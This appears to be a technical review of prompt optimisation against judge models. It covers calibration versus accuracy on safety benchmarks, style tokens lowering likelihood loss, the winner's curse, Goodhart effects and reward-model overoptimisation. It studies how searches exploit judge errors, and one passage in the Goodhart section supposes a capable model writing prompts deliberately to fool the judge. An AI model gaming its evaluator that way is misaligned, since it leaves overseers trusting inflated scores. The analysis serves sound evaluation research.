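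This applies to prompts the rule that Berta and colleagues recommend for choosing among saved versions of a network. They suggest that it can also guide the choice of other settings, arguably including prompts. *Post-Hoc Reversal* gives a further reason to expect the rule to help on UnsafeBench in particular. In its experiments, the model that was best before such corrections was the wrong choice most often when the labels were noisy. UnsafeBench's labels are noisy. Qu and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement between annotators and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Every mislabelled image heavily penalises a prompt under which the model is confidently right, and recalibration softens that penalty for all prompts before they are compared.

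### Averaging all 15 wordings

A developer without labelled images can't fit a recalibration function. Weng and colleagues recommend instead asking the model the same question in all 15 wordings and averaging the 15 values of $p_U$. On 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, this average had a lower test loss than any single wording without recalibration. On the UnsafeBench test images, its loss was 0.623 for Qwen and 0.654 for Gemma, compared with 1.218 and 1.723 for the best single wordings.

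Averaging the probabilities from the 15 wordings limits extreme losses. If 14 wordings lead the model to give the correct letter almost no probability and the other leads it to give 50%, the average is still at least 3.3%, so the loss is at most 3.4 nats. More generally, the loss of the average on an image is at most $\log 15$, or 2.7 nats, above the loss of the best wording for that image. The wordings rarely all give the correct letter a tiny probability on the same image, so the average has few very large losses.

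Much of this gain is again a change in confidence. The average's AUROC on UnsafeBench was 0.766 for Qwen and 0.780 for Gemma, slightly below the median single wording (0.774 and 0.792). A developer who compared only the losses would think the average was far better than a typical wording at recognising unsafe images, but it was only about as good. The average was still a real improvement over C3, and caught 31.0% of the unsafe images for Qwen and 33.1% for Gemma at the 5% target.

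The method multiplies the number of queries by 15, although fewer would be enough. Averaging a typical subset of three wordings captured about 60% of the reduction in loss, and a typical subset of five captured about 76%.

The average can itself be recalibrated on labelled images, and then the comparison between the repairs depends on the benchmark. These are the test losses, averaged over the seven models:

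| | UnsafeBench | HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, selected by raw loss | 0.982 | 1.407 |
| One wording, selected together with its recalibration | 0.546 | 0.680 |
| Average of 15 wordings | 0.624 | 0.743 |
| Average of 15 wordings, recalibrated | 0.566 | 0.651 |
| Constant guess of 40% | 0.666 | 0.685 |

On UnsafeBench, the single recalibrated wording had a lower loss than the recalibrated average for all seven models. On HoliSafe-Bench, the recalibrated average did better for six of the seven, and for four the difference was larger than chance would explain. Gemma changed the most. With wording C2 and isotonic regression, its loss rose from 0.521 on UnsafeBench to 0.758 on HoliSafe-Bench, which is worse than always answering 50%. Its recalibrated average had a loss of 0.659 on HoliSafe-Bench. The function fitted to one wording on UnsafeBench evidently captured something specific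 to that set of images.

The second benchmark, though, differs in its task as well as its images. Each of the 4,031 items in *HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) pairs an image with a written request, and a harmless photograph can become unsafe because of what the user asks about it. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, tested 14 open models on the benchmark with the images removed. The median AUROC was still 0.831, so a model can do well by reading only the request.

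There is also some doubt about what the labels describe. Lee and colleagues treat four of their five combinations of image and request as unsafe, yet only 43% of the items in the tests by Weng and colleagues are labelled unsafe. There are 960 unsafe images with two requests each and 836 safe images with three, so labels based on the image alone would give almost exactly that share. If the labels do work that way, a model that flagged a harmful request about a harmless photograph would be marked wrong. The reversal is good evidence that a recalibrated prompt can lose its advantage when the task changes, but it doesn't show which of these changes was responsible.

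Neither repair kept the false-alarm rate at the intended 5% on HoliSafe-Bench. With thresholds set to give that rate on the training images, the single recalibrated wording wrongly flagged 19.5% of the safe items and the recalibrated average 17.4%.

### How far the result extends

Selecting by loss led to an AUROC below 0.5 on UnsafeBench for only two of the seven models. For the other five, the selected wordings had AUROCs between 0.652 and 0.772 on the test images. At the 5% target, these wordings caught 22.7% of the unsafe images on average, while the wordings selected for that target caught 29.2%. Weng and colleagues describe the C3 result as an observation about two selections and do not claim that it would recur with other models or wordings.

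They also made one choice from a fixed list. Nobody rewrote C3, scored the rewrites and repeated the process, as PMPO does, so the study can't show whether such a loop would move towards prompts like C3 or away from them. The 15 wordings were all meant to express the same task, whereas an optimiser's rewrites can add useful content, such as a definition of "unsafe", which could lower both the loss and the error rate.

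The verdicts were single letters, and a model's written replies may not match its letter scores. In an example from Barrios and Barrios, a user stands on a railway track and asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains. Two models gave this scene a higher probability of being unsafe than a view of a rail yard from above, but when they answered the user's question, both explained shutter speeds and neither mentioned the track.

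One-letter answers make the cause of C3's low loss easier to identify. The reference answer had no phrasing, length or layout for the model to predict, so the loss could fall only if the probabilities of the two labels changed.

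## How the style and format of reference answers lower the loss

When the reference answer is a worked solution instead of a single letter, only a few of its tokens determine whether it is right. The rest are phrasing and layout, such as "First, we note that", line breaks and the words that introduce the result. The loss weights every token equally, so a prompt that describes the style of the reference answers can lower the loss without helping the judge find the answer.

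Suppose a solution consists of 95 stylistic tokens, with a loss of 0.5 nats each, and five decisive tokens, with a loss of 1.0 nat each. One new prompt describes the style and lowers the loss on every stylistic token by 0.1 nats. Another explains the method and halves the loss on the decisive tokens.

| | Each stylistic token | Each decisive token | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.525 |
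| Style prompt | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.430 |
| Method prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| Perfect method prompt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.475 |

The optimiser selects the style prompt, which raises the probability of a typical stylistic token from 61% to 67%, over the method prompt, which raises the joint probability of the five decisive tokens from 0.7% to 8%. It would still select the style prompt if the method prompt raised that joint probability to 100%. Summing the token losses instead of averaging them doesn't change the selection, because the reference answer has the same length under every prompt.

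Recalibration can't correct this, because the style prompt improves the judge's predictions of the reference text and doesn't just change its confidence. The improvement is in predicting style and format, which have no bearing on whether the answer is right.

### Worked solutions as references

The PMPO paper uses full worked solutions as references for AQUA-RAT and for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For BIG-Bench Hard, it compares the correct option with the wrong ones, which leaves little room for style. The GMPO paper uses worked solutions for BIG-Bench Hard as well. GPT-4o wrote these solutions and then checked which were correct. The loss on those tasks therefore depends partly on how well a prompt prepares the judges for GPT-4o's writing style.

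For example, GMPO's final prompt for recommending films instructs the model to finish with "The answer is (X)". If GPT-4o's solutions end that way, this instruction makes the closing words almost certain, whichever option is correct.

A small rewording lowered PMPO's loss on AQUA-RAT slightly more than introducing a full set of instructions did. The loss fell from 1.846 to 1.796 between rounds 17 and 19, the largest drop between published prompts, although both versions list essentially the same five steps and ask for a detailed rationale. One heading changed from "Perform Calculations" to "Execute Calculations". At the start, replacing "Let's think step by step" with a full set of instructions had lowered the loss from 1.974 to 1.926. Zhao and colleagues don't report which tokens became more probable, so style is only a plausible explanation.

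Layout can also improve the answers. On the multi-step arithmetic task in BIG-Bench Hard, Qwen2.5-14B got 5.2% right when told to output only the final answer and 96.8% right with "Let's think step by step". A prompt that leads the model to write in the style of a worked solution may also lead it to work through the problem. A lower loss doesn't show whether a prompt has done this or has only matched the references' phrasing.

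### Probability on the answer options

Format affects the loss on short answers too. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that different wordings of the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability.

For a multiple-choice question, the effect of format is easy to separate out. Let $m$ be the total probability that the judge gives to the listed options, and let $q$ be the correct option's share of that total. The probability of the correct option is $mq$, so

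$$\text{loss} = -\log m - \log q$$

Only the shares determine which option the judge picks. Suppose there are two options and a prompt gives $m = 0.5$ and $q = 0.6$. The judge picks the correct option, and the loss is 1.204 nats. If another prompt raises $m$ to 1 and lowers $q$ to 0.4, the judge picks the wrong option, but the loss falls to 0.916 nats.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, measured $m$ for six models. In one test on MMLU, showing the models the answer options without the question raised the average $m$ from 0% to 67%, but raised accuracy by only about six percentage points, to 30% (guessing gives 25%). Then adding the question raised $m$ by three points and accuracy by twelve.

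They also varied the prompt format and the number of examples in the prompt. For two models without instruction tuning, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, the formats that put more probability on the options tended to give lower accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.84 on MMLU for both. For the two strongest models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which had instruction tuning, the correlations were 1.00 and 0.98. Most current judges also have instruction tuning, so a higher $m$ may be a better sign of accuracy today than it was for the older models. A prompt can still lower the loss by raising $m$ without improving $q$.

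PMPO's pairwise loss avoids this problem on multiple-choice tasks, because $m$ cancels out of the ratio between the correct and wrong options.

### Which tokens carry the information

Some of the best evidence on long answers comes from several recent training methods that have a model write out its reasoning, then reward it based on how probable the reference answer is after that reasoning. The reasoning has the same role as the prompt in prompt optimisation, because both come before the reference answer and change its probability.

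In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) looked at which reference tokens change in probability depending on the reasoning. For one task, revising a paragraph of a scientific paper after reviewers' comments, they sampled 16 attempts and ranked them by hand. The summed log probability of the reference tokens agreed only weakly with their ranking. It was higher for an attempt in which the model gave up than for one in which the model correctly noticed that a section had moved. The better attempt scored lower because it reduced the probability of a single token, the section number "2".

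In the data sets they inspected, the reasoning typically had a noticeable effect on only 2–3% of the reference tokens, and in a set of legal contracts often on less than 1%. The assumption above that five tokens in a hundred are decisive is therefore generous.

The other tokens also add noise, especially those with very low probabilities. Xu and colleagues found that mismatches of style or formatting can move a token's log probability anywhere between −4 and −25, although its probability hardly changes. *RLPR* (2025) gives an example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, for which the loss is 5.07 nats. Raising the first probability to 0.05 lowers the loss to 3.46, although the judge still gives that token a very low probability. In the 100-token example the decisive tokens have a combined loss of only 5 nats, so one token in an unexpected format could add more loss than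 all of them together.

Xu and colleagues then trained models with different rewards. On paragraph revision and medical questions, which have long answers, models trained on the average log probability did no better than the untrained model, winning 49.5% and 48.0% of comparisons with it. Averaging the probabilities instead of their logarithms, which limits the effect of very unlikely tokens, raised the win rates to 54.3% and 52.3%. Giving more weight to tokens whose probabilities changed with the reasoning, and capping extreme probabilities, raised them further to 57.8% and 54.2%.

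The plain average log probability did work on two other tasks. It raised accuracy on financial questions with short answers from 58.1% to 66.4%, and the score on contract review, where answers have a fixed format, from 68.1 to 73.6. This fits the idea that style matters most when there is a lot of it to predict.

### Short and long answers in training

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* provides the strongest evidence that lowering the loss can be a good objective. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on mathematics problems with short final answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B on the MATH benchmark.

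| | Right answers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1% | 67.3 |
| Training to give the reference answer directly | 14.4% | 2.6 |
| Training on log probability after reasoning | 43.3% | 2.2 |
| Training on correctness after reasoning | 42.7% | 13.9 |

Models trained on log probability gave as many right answers as models trained on correctness, at least when they always chose the most probable next token. The reference answers were only a few tokens long, so there was little style to learn.

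The table also shows that comparing models by perplexity can be misleading. The model that learned to answer directly had the fewest right answers, but its perplexity was far lower than that of the model trained on correctness. The same was true of the other model and on a second data set. Part of the reason is that the direct-answer model no longer reasoned before answering, but choosing between those two models by loss would still have meant choosing the one with a third of the other's accuracy.

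With long reference answers, training on log probability nearly eliminated the reasoning. On mathematical proofs, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to nine, while perplexity improved from 3.62 to 3.04. A model trained with no reasoning also reached 3.04. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues added penalties to keep the reasoning long, the loss got worse. Before training, the reference answer tended to be less probable after longer reasoning, which would explain why the reasoning became shorter.

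*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites this study as a reason to suspect that some apparent gains from such rewards come from shorter rather than better reasoning. A prompt optimiser might similarly favour instructions to start the solution immediately. But nobody marked the proofs, so it is unclear whether they got worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also suggest that a long answer may give a model enough room to reason internally while writing it.

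### Longer answers on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval 2.0 tests models on 805 open-ended instructions. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from a reference system, and because such graders tend to favour long answers, the benchmark also reports a win rate with the effect of length removed. Zhao and colleagues compared GMPO with PMPO on this benchmark, using Qwen2.5-14B to write the answers:

| | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
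|---|---|---|---|
| No optimised prompt | 32.13% | 36.93% | 1,814 |
| PMPO | 51.49% | 42.57% | 2,361 |
| GMPO | 48.58% | 45.56% | 2,186 |

PMPO's prompt made the answers 30% longer and raised the win rate by 19.4 percentage points, but only 5.6 points of that gain remained after length control. GMPO's prompt made them 21% longer, and 8.6 of its 16.5 points remained. PMPO's lead in the raw win rate is small enough to be due to chance. GMPO's lead of 3.0 points after length control is about two and a half standard errors if the two results are treated as independent.

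This suggests that PMPO's search found a prompt that improved the answers less than the raw win rate implies. One possible cause is how its pairwise loss treats length. Suppose the preferred answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 200, and the judge initially finds them equally probable. A new prompt then makes every token of both answers slightly more predictable, by 0.01 nats. The preferred answer's log-probability rises by 4 nats and the rejected one's by 2, so PMPO's loss, as published, falls from 0.693 to 0.127 only because the preferred answer is longer. GMPO averages over the tokens before comparing the answers, so both averages change by the same 0.01 nats and the difference between them stays the same.

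The comparison doesn't show that this happened, or that style was the cause. Neither paper reports whether the preferred answers in the training data were longer. GMPO also used three judges instead of one, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the candidate prompts, ran for fewer rounds and added the loss on the preferred answer to its objective. Any of these could explain the difference. The raw win rates also reflect the grader's bias towards long answers, which would favour a wordy prompt however the search had found it.

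### Calibration of long text

The usual check of calibration, which compares stated probabilities with actual frequencies, doesn't work for long text, because almost no exact text occurs twice. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, use a definition from earlier work that compares two averages instead. A model $M$ is entropy calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim M}\big[-\log p_M(\hat{y} \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{human}}\big[-\log p_M(y \mid x)\big]$$

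The left side is the model's entropy, which is its average loss on text it has written, and the right side is its average loss on human text. A model with too little entropy is overconfident and its writing becomes repetitive, while one with too much is underconfident and its writing becomes incoherent.

The definition also applies to the earlier example of two prompts for yes/no questions. Under prompt A, the judge is 99% confident but only 80% accurate. Its entropy is 0.056 nats and its loss is 0.929, so it is badly overconfident. Under prompt B, entropy and loss are both 0.611. Entropy calibration is a weaker requirement than ordinary calibration because overconfidence on some texts can cancel out underconfidence on others.

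Cao and colleagues had models with up to 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs. Before instruction tuning, the models' loss per token stayed level or fell slightly through a human-written text. But when the models wrote, their entropy per token rose, because each new token depended on earlier ones that might contain mistakes. Larger models were hardly better than small ones on articles and stories, but they were better on code.

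At every step, the program gives a likelihood judge the correct earlier tokens of the reference answer, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that a model can write a solution of the same length without going wrong.

Instruction tuning and lowering the sampling temperature both reduce a model's entropy, and Cao and colleagues found that both also raise its loss on human text. People lower the temperature because it makes the text better, though less varied. A change that improves a model's writing can therefore raise its loss on human text.

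Measuring entropy calibration probably wouldn't reveal that a prompt had lowered the loss only through style. Such a prompt makes the reference answers more predictable and the model's own writing more uniform, so the loss and the entropy could fall by the same amount, leaving the gap that entropy calibration measures unchanged. A more direct check is whether the prompt also lowers the loss on wrong answers written in the same style.

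## How the search selects for the judge's errors

A judge's loss can be slightly wrong about every prompt and still be a good guide when comparing only two or three. The risk grows with the number of candidates, because the prompt with the lowest loss out of many is probably one the judge overrates. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. As *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, the best-scoring option has probably benefited from favourable noise, so ordinary estimates of its quality are too optimistic.

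### A model of the selection

Suppose a candidate prompt's measured gain is its true gain plus an error specific to the judge, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Measured gains then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the best of 100 candidates has an average measured gain of $2.51 \times \sqrt{2} = 3.55$. True gain and error have the same variance, so each contributes half of that on average, or 1.77. The errors still average zero over all 100 candidates, and the winner's error is large only because the search picked it by a score that includes the error.

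*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula. Provided that nobody chose the current prompt on the same examples, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, $\kappa_K$ is the expected largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, and $h^2$ is the share of the variance in measured gains that comes from true gains. In the example above, $h^2$ is one half. Animal breeders use the same reasoning to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage, in milk yield for instance, their offspring will inherit.

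PMPO scores up to 240 rewrites in a full run and GMPO up to 90. In the model, cutting the number of candidates from 240 to 90 lowers the winner's average error only from 1.98 to 1.75, and it lowers the true gain by the same amount. The average error is already 1.15 with the twelve rewrites in a single PMPO round.

Real runs differ from the model because PMPO's candidates are not independent draws. Rewrites of the same prompt resemble one another, which leaves less variation to select from. But each round starts from the last winner, and rewrites that keep much of its wording can also keep its error and add to it. Zhao and colleagues also aim the rewriting at the three examples with the highest loss. Some are just hard questions. Others may have oddly phrased reference answers, or the judge may have been confidently wrong on them, and in those cases a change in style or confidence can lower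 the loss a lot.

PMPO keeps the current prompt unless a rewrite has a lower loss, but this offers limited protection. Suppose all twelve rewrites in the first round make the answers worse by one unit, and the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of one unit. Each rewrite has a 16% chance of looking better than the starting prompt, so there is an 87% chance that at least one does. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a single harmful rewrite that passes such a test has an average error of 1.53 units, so it appears to improve the answers by about half a unit. In later rounds, the current prompt is a past winner with a score that overstates its quality, which makes it harder to replace.

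### Overfitting to the examples and to the judge

Part of the error comes from the small number of examples. PMPO trains on at most 50, and a prompt can suit those 50 by luck. Suppose 240 prompts are equally good, and their losses on a single question vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. On 50 questions, the prompt with the lowest average loss would appear about 0.20 nats better than it is. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) calls this bias context overfitting. The paper's bound on the bias shrinks only with the inverse square root of the number of scored examples, and the paper proves that no bound can shrink faster.

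Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured how much of a reported gain luck could explain. They compared 36 prompts on CivilComments, a set of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not, by measuring accuracy on whichever of eight groups of comments scored lowest. The best prompt raised this accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. They estimated, by resampling the test data, that the best of 36 prompts would gain 2.7 points on average even if none were truly better. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence contradicts another, the best gain was 3.8 points against 1.4 expected by chance, so that gain was probably real.

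The effect can be much larger if the search sees the test questions. In an experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), accuracy was 95.3% when the optimiser received the test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it didn't. This kind of overfitting often shows in the prompt. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that grow longer and accumulate narrow instructions for particular examples. PMPO's rewriting instructions for large models forbid this, but its algebra prompt still narrowed to geometric shapes.

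Testing on new examples reveals overfitting to the old ones, because luck on particular examples doesn't carry over, but it doesn't reveal an error that the judge makes on all examples of the same kind. Suppose the measured gain is the sum of three independent parts, each with a standard deviation of 1: the true gain, the judge's general error and luck on the training examples. The best of 100 candidates then has a measured gain of 4.34 on average, with 1.45 from each part. Scoring it on new examples with the same judge gives 2.90, twice the true gain.

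More training data doesn't solve this either. With four times as many examples, the luck in the winner's score falls from 1.45 to 0.42, but the judge's error rises to 1.67, as does the true gain. The search gets better at finding prompts the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Prompt C3, for example, won on 8,109 images.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same distinction. Testing a prompt on new questions can reveal that it has memorised cases, but can miss a shortcut that works on the judge for every question. A second judge can reveal that shortcut even on the old questions. Wahi's earlier paper, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), reports such a shortcut with a grading judge. One rewrite raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge rewarded, but the system became no more precise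 at identifying defects. Testing on new cases with the same judge would probably have confirmed the apparent improvement.

A search against one judge can also find gains that mostly hold under another judge. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, the optimised prompts beat a rival method's by 0.18 points with the Llama judge that guided the search and by 0.12 points with Mistral-Large. The selection model predicts a smaller lead with the second judge, but with ten prompts per method, the difference between the two leads could be due to chance.

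Prompts can also overfit to the model that uses them, even when human labels replace the judge. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly improved Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on the group where it had originally done worst. None of the gains held on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts made at least one of those models significantly worse. If the gains had come only from lucky selection, they would have shrunk towards zero rather than become losses, so the prompts probably exploited something specific to Gemma. The scores were accuracies, so this overfitting did not require miscalibration.

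### Errors that a search can exploit

An error in the judge's loss does no harm if it is the same under every prompt, however many prompts the search compares. A judge whose loss is always 0.4 nats too high still ranks the prompts correctly. Wahi makes this point about any score that equals true quality plus a constant. An overconfident judge is therefore safe to search against as long as its calibration loss is the same under every prompt. The search can exploit an error only if the error varies with something that the wording can change, such as the judge's confidence or how strongly it expects the references' style.

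A judge can do well in ordinary tests and still be exploitable. Wahi notes that a type of mistake may be too rare to affect a calibration measurement but still dominate the results of a search.

If the error varies but is unrelated to quality, the search wastes some of its effort without making the answers worse on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the expected quality in this case. For a true gain $q$ and an error $e$ that are independent and normal with mean zero, and a measured gain $m = q + e$,

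$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid m] = m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

A higher score then always means higher expected quality. Even if the error varies three times as much as the true gain, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an average true gain of 0.79.

Selecting for a higher score can make answers worse when the error is negatively correlated with quality and varies more than the true gain. If the correlation is $\rho$, expected quality falls as the score rises whenever $-\rho$ times the error's standard deviation exceeds that of the true gain. With an error of standard deviation 2 and a correlation of −0.8, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has a measured gain of 3.4, made up of an error of 4.5 and a fall in true quality of 1.1. Prompt C3 fits this pattern because its better calibration loss outweighed its worse refinement loss.

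Quality can also fall because errors dominate the very highest scores. Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs. The two with the highest scores are poor, but a model produces them only 4% of the time. The third-highest is the best of the five. Suppose a program samples several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Wahi's probabilities give these averages:

| Outputs sampled | Score | True quality |
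|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A small search more than doubles the quality because it mostly finds the third output. With 100 samples, the program nearly always finds one of the two overrated outputs, and the quality is slightly lower than with no selection.

### Kinds of Goodhart effect

In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant divided the effects of Goodhart's law into four kinds, which Gao and colleagues apply to learned scores. The 1.77 in the selection model is an example of *regressional* Goodhart, in which the winner's score includes favourable noise. Gao and colleagues also point out that ordinary overfitting is a case of Goodhart's law in which the measure is the score on a finite sample.

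*Extremal* Goodhart happens when score and quality are correlated over the usual range but not at the extremes, as with the five outputs. A prompt optimiser could cause it by finding a wording unlike anything in the judge's training data.

*Causal* Goodhart happens when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Longer answers may be better on average because they contain more information, but padding an answer adds length without adding information. The layout of worked solutions is a likely example in prompt optimisation, since a prompt can produce the layout without the reasoning.

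*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a system that manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues considered their models, from 2022 or earlier, too weak to do this. A likelihood judge leaves less room for manipulation than a grading judge because it scores only existing reference answers. However, a language model writes the candidate prompts, and a capable one could write them to exploit the judge. PMPO's instructions to small proposal models even say that the cross-entropy on the examples is high and ask for the causes to be fixed. Zhao and colleagues report no deliberate exploitation.

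### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of how score and quality diverge, though they did not optimise prompts. They used reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and smaller ones trained on its verdicts gave the imperfect scores to be optimised. They then either sampled $n$ answers and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-$n$), or trained the language model to get high scores.

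With more optimisation, true quality first rose and then fell, while the imperfect score kept rising. For best-of-$n$, true quality followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's original ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline smaller. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

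Optimising an imperfect reward does not always make the true reward fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on imperfect rewards in small simulated environments such as grids and trees. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses selection among a fixed model's answers. It distinguishes four outcomes as the search grows: quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Its main theorem, which rules out a second turning point for any bounded measure of quality, is too broad. Suppose quality is 1 in the bottom half of the ranking by score and again between the top 10% and the top 0.1%, and 0 everywhere else. Average quality then falls from 0.60 without selection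 to 0.39 for the best of three, rises to 0.95 for the best of 50, and falls almost to zero for the best of 5,000. The theorem holds if quality itself has at most one turning point along the ranking.

In one experiment, score and quality agreed except on the top 5% of 60,000 answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. With about 50 or more samples, a rule that sometimes picked a lower-scoring answer gave 10% higher true quality than always picking the highest-scoring one.

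The mathematics of best-of-$n$ applies directly to a single batch of prompts if a program draws them independently and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It doesn't apply to PMPO's loop, where each winning prompt changes which prompts come next. The constants that Gao and colleagues fitted for answers don't apply in either case. A comparable curve for prompts would plot accuracy against the number of rewrites scored, but PMPO's published loss curve doesn't include accuracies.

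### Weights, selection and prompts

Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt as ways of optimising against an imperfect score. It uses mathematics and published cases, with no new experiments on language models. For prompts, the main evidence is the jump in the grading judge's pass rate, which compares only before and after, so it can't show the shape of a curve.

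The three methods differ in how far they can move a model's behaviour. With best-of-$n$, the KL divergence from the original outputs is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 4.5 nats for 240 samples. Scoring 240 prompts sets no such limit, because a single new line in a prompt can change every answer. For the same reason, capping the number or length of edits doesn't limit the divergence either.

Limiting the change in behaviour itself does limit how much the average error can rise. Wahi shows that if the score's error on any output lies within a range of width $M$, a change of $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ nats in the output distribution can raise the average error by at most $M\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. But a small change can still greatly reduce quality if the score overrates an output that is already common. As a stand-in for prompts, Wahi lets the probabilities of the five outputs shift in only one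 direction or its reverse, and by a limited amount. With the scores in the table above, quality ended at 0.60, because the limit kept the rare, overrated outputs from becoming dominant. With different scores that overrated the most common output, which was also the worst, the average score rose from 0.75 to 0.87 while quality fell from 0.31 to 0.04.

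## When the judge grades written answers instead

A grading judge is well calibrated if its marks match the quality of the answers, so that answers given 7 out of 10 deserve a 7 on average. Checking this requires a separate measure of quality, usually marks that people have given to some of the same answers. A lenient judge's marks are too high on average, and a severe judge's are too low. A judge can also bunch its marks towards the middle, marking bad answers too high and good answers too low.

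### Leniency, severity and bunching

Judges that rank answers about equally well can differ greatly in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B's marks averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below. All twelve models' correlations with the human marks were between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to every mark doesn't change a correlation, so correlations don't measure severity.

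A judge's mean squared error is the square of its average offset plus the variance of its remaining errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a root-mean-square error of 243 points, the largest of the twelve judges. Removing its offset would reduce that to about 153 points, the smallest of the twelve. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge, and without its offset it would have the largest error, about 180 points. The offset resembles calibration loss because a simple remapping removes it. The remaining error resembles refinement loss, although it can still include some bunching.

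Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found that language models bunched their scores when grading clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models scored the worst drawings too high and the best too low. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each score, did not fix this. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about as often as the best specialised image model, so this common measure of agreement did not reveal the problem.

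Sunkavalli's judges gave the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points more than people did, and the strongest fifth 216 points fewer. This comparison can make bunching look larger than it is, because the essays with the highest human marks include some that people marked too generously. Sunkavalli therefore repeated the test on four sets of English essays with two human markers, using one marker's scores to sort the essays and the other's for comparison. The bunching remained on two sets, was absent on one and reversed on another.

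### What carries over from likelihood judges

If a judge's scores are all off by the same amount, the same prompt still wins. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a main judge and five others, of differing strictness, graded twelve AI systems on German law problems. The five other judges' rankings of the systems correlated with the main judge's at 0.92 to 0.97.

Bunching is also harmless if each mark is a linear function of quality, $m = a + bq$ with $b > 0$, because average marks then put prompts in the same order as average quality. A curved relationship can change the order. Suppose a judge marks accurately up to 8 out of 10 and gives 8 to anything better. One prompt produces answers worth 10 half the time and 4 the other half, for a true average of 7. Another always produces answers worth 6.5. The judge's averages are 6 and 6.5, so the search selects the worse prompt. A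 judge that never gives less than 3 favours prompts that sometimes fail badly.

With a likelihood judge, a prompt can lower the loss by changing the judge's confidence, even if the answers stay the same. A grading judge is given only the text of the answers, so a prompt can improve the marks only by changing what the target model writes. Marks also have a minimum and a maximum, so a few confident errors can't dominate the average as they can with log loss.

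The target can still write in a style that the judge overrates. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming. A human expert gave it 1, because the program never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. A search can exploit this leniency by finding prompts that make the target's work look tidier.

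People often check judges on human writing, but a prompt optimiser has the judge grade only model-written answers. The main judge used by Nagl and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini, gave almost the same marks on average as the human graders. But its marks correlated with theirs at only 0.64 on solutions written by language models, compared with 0.76 on solutions that people had written or co-written.

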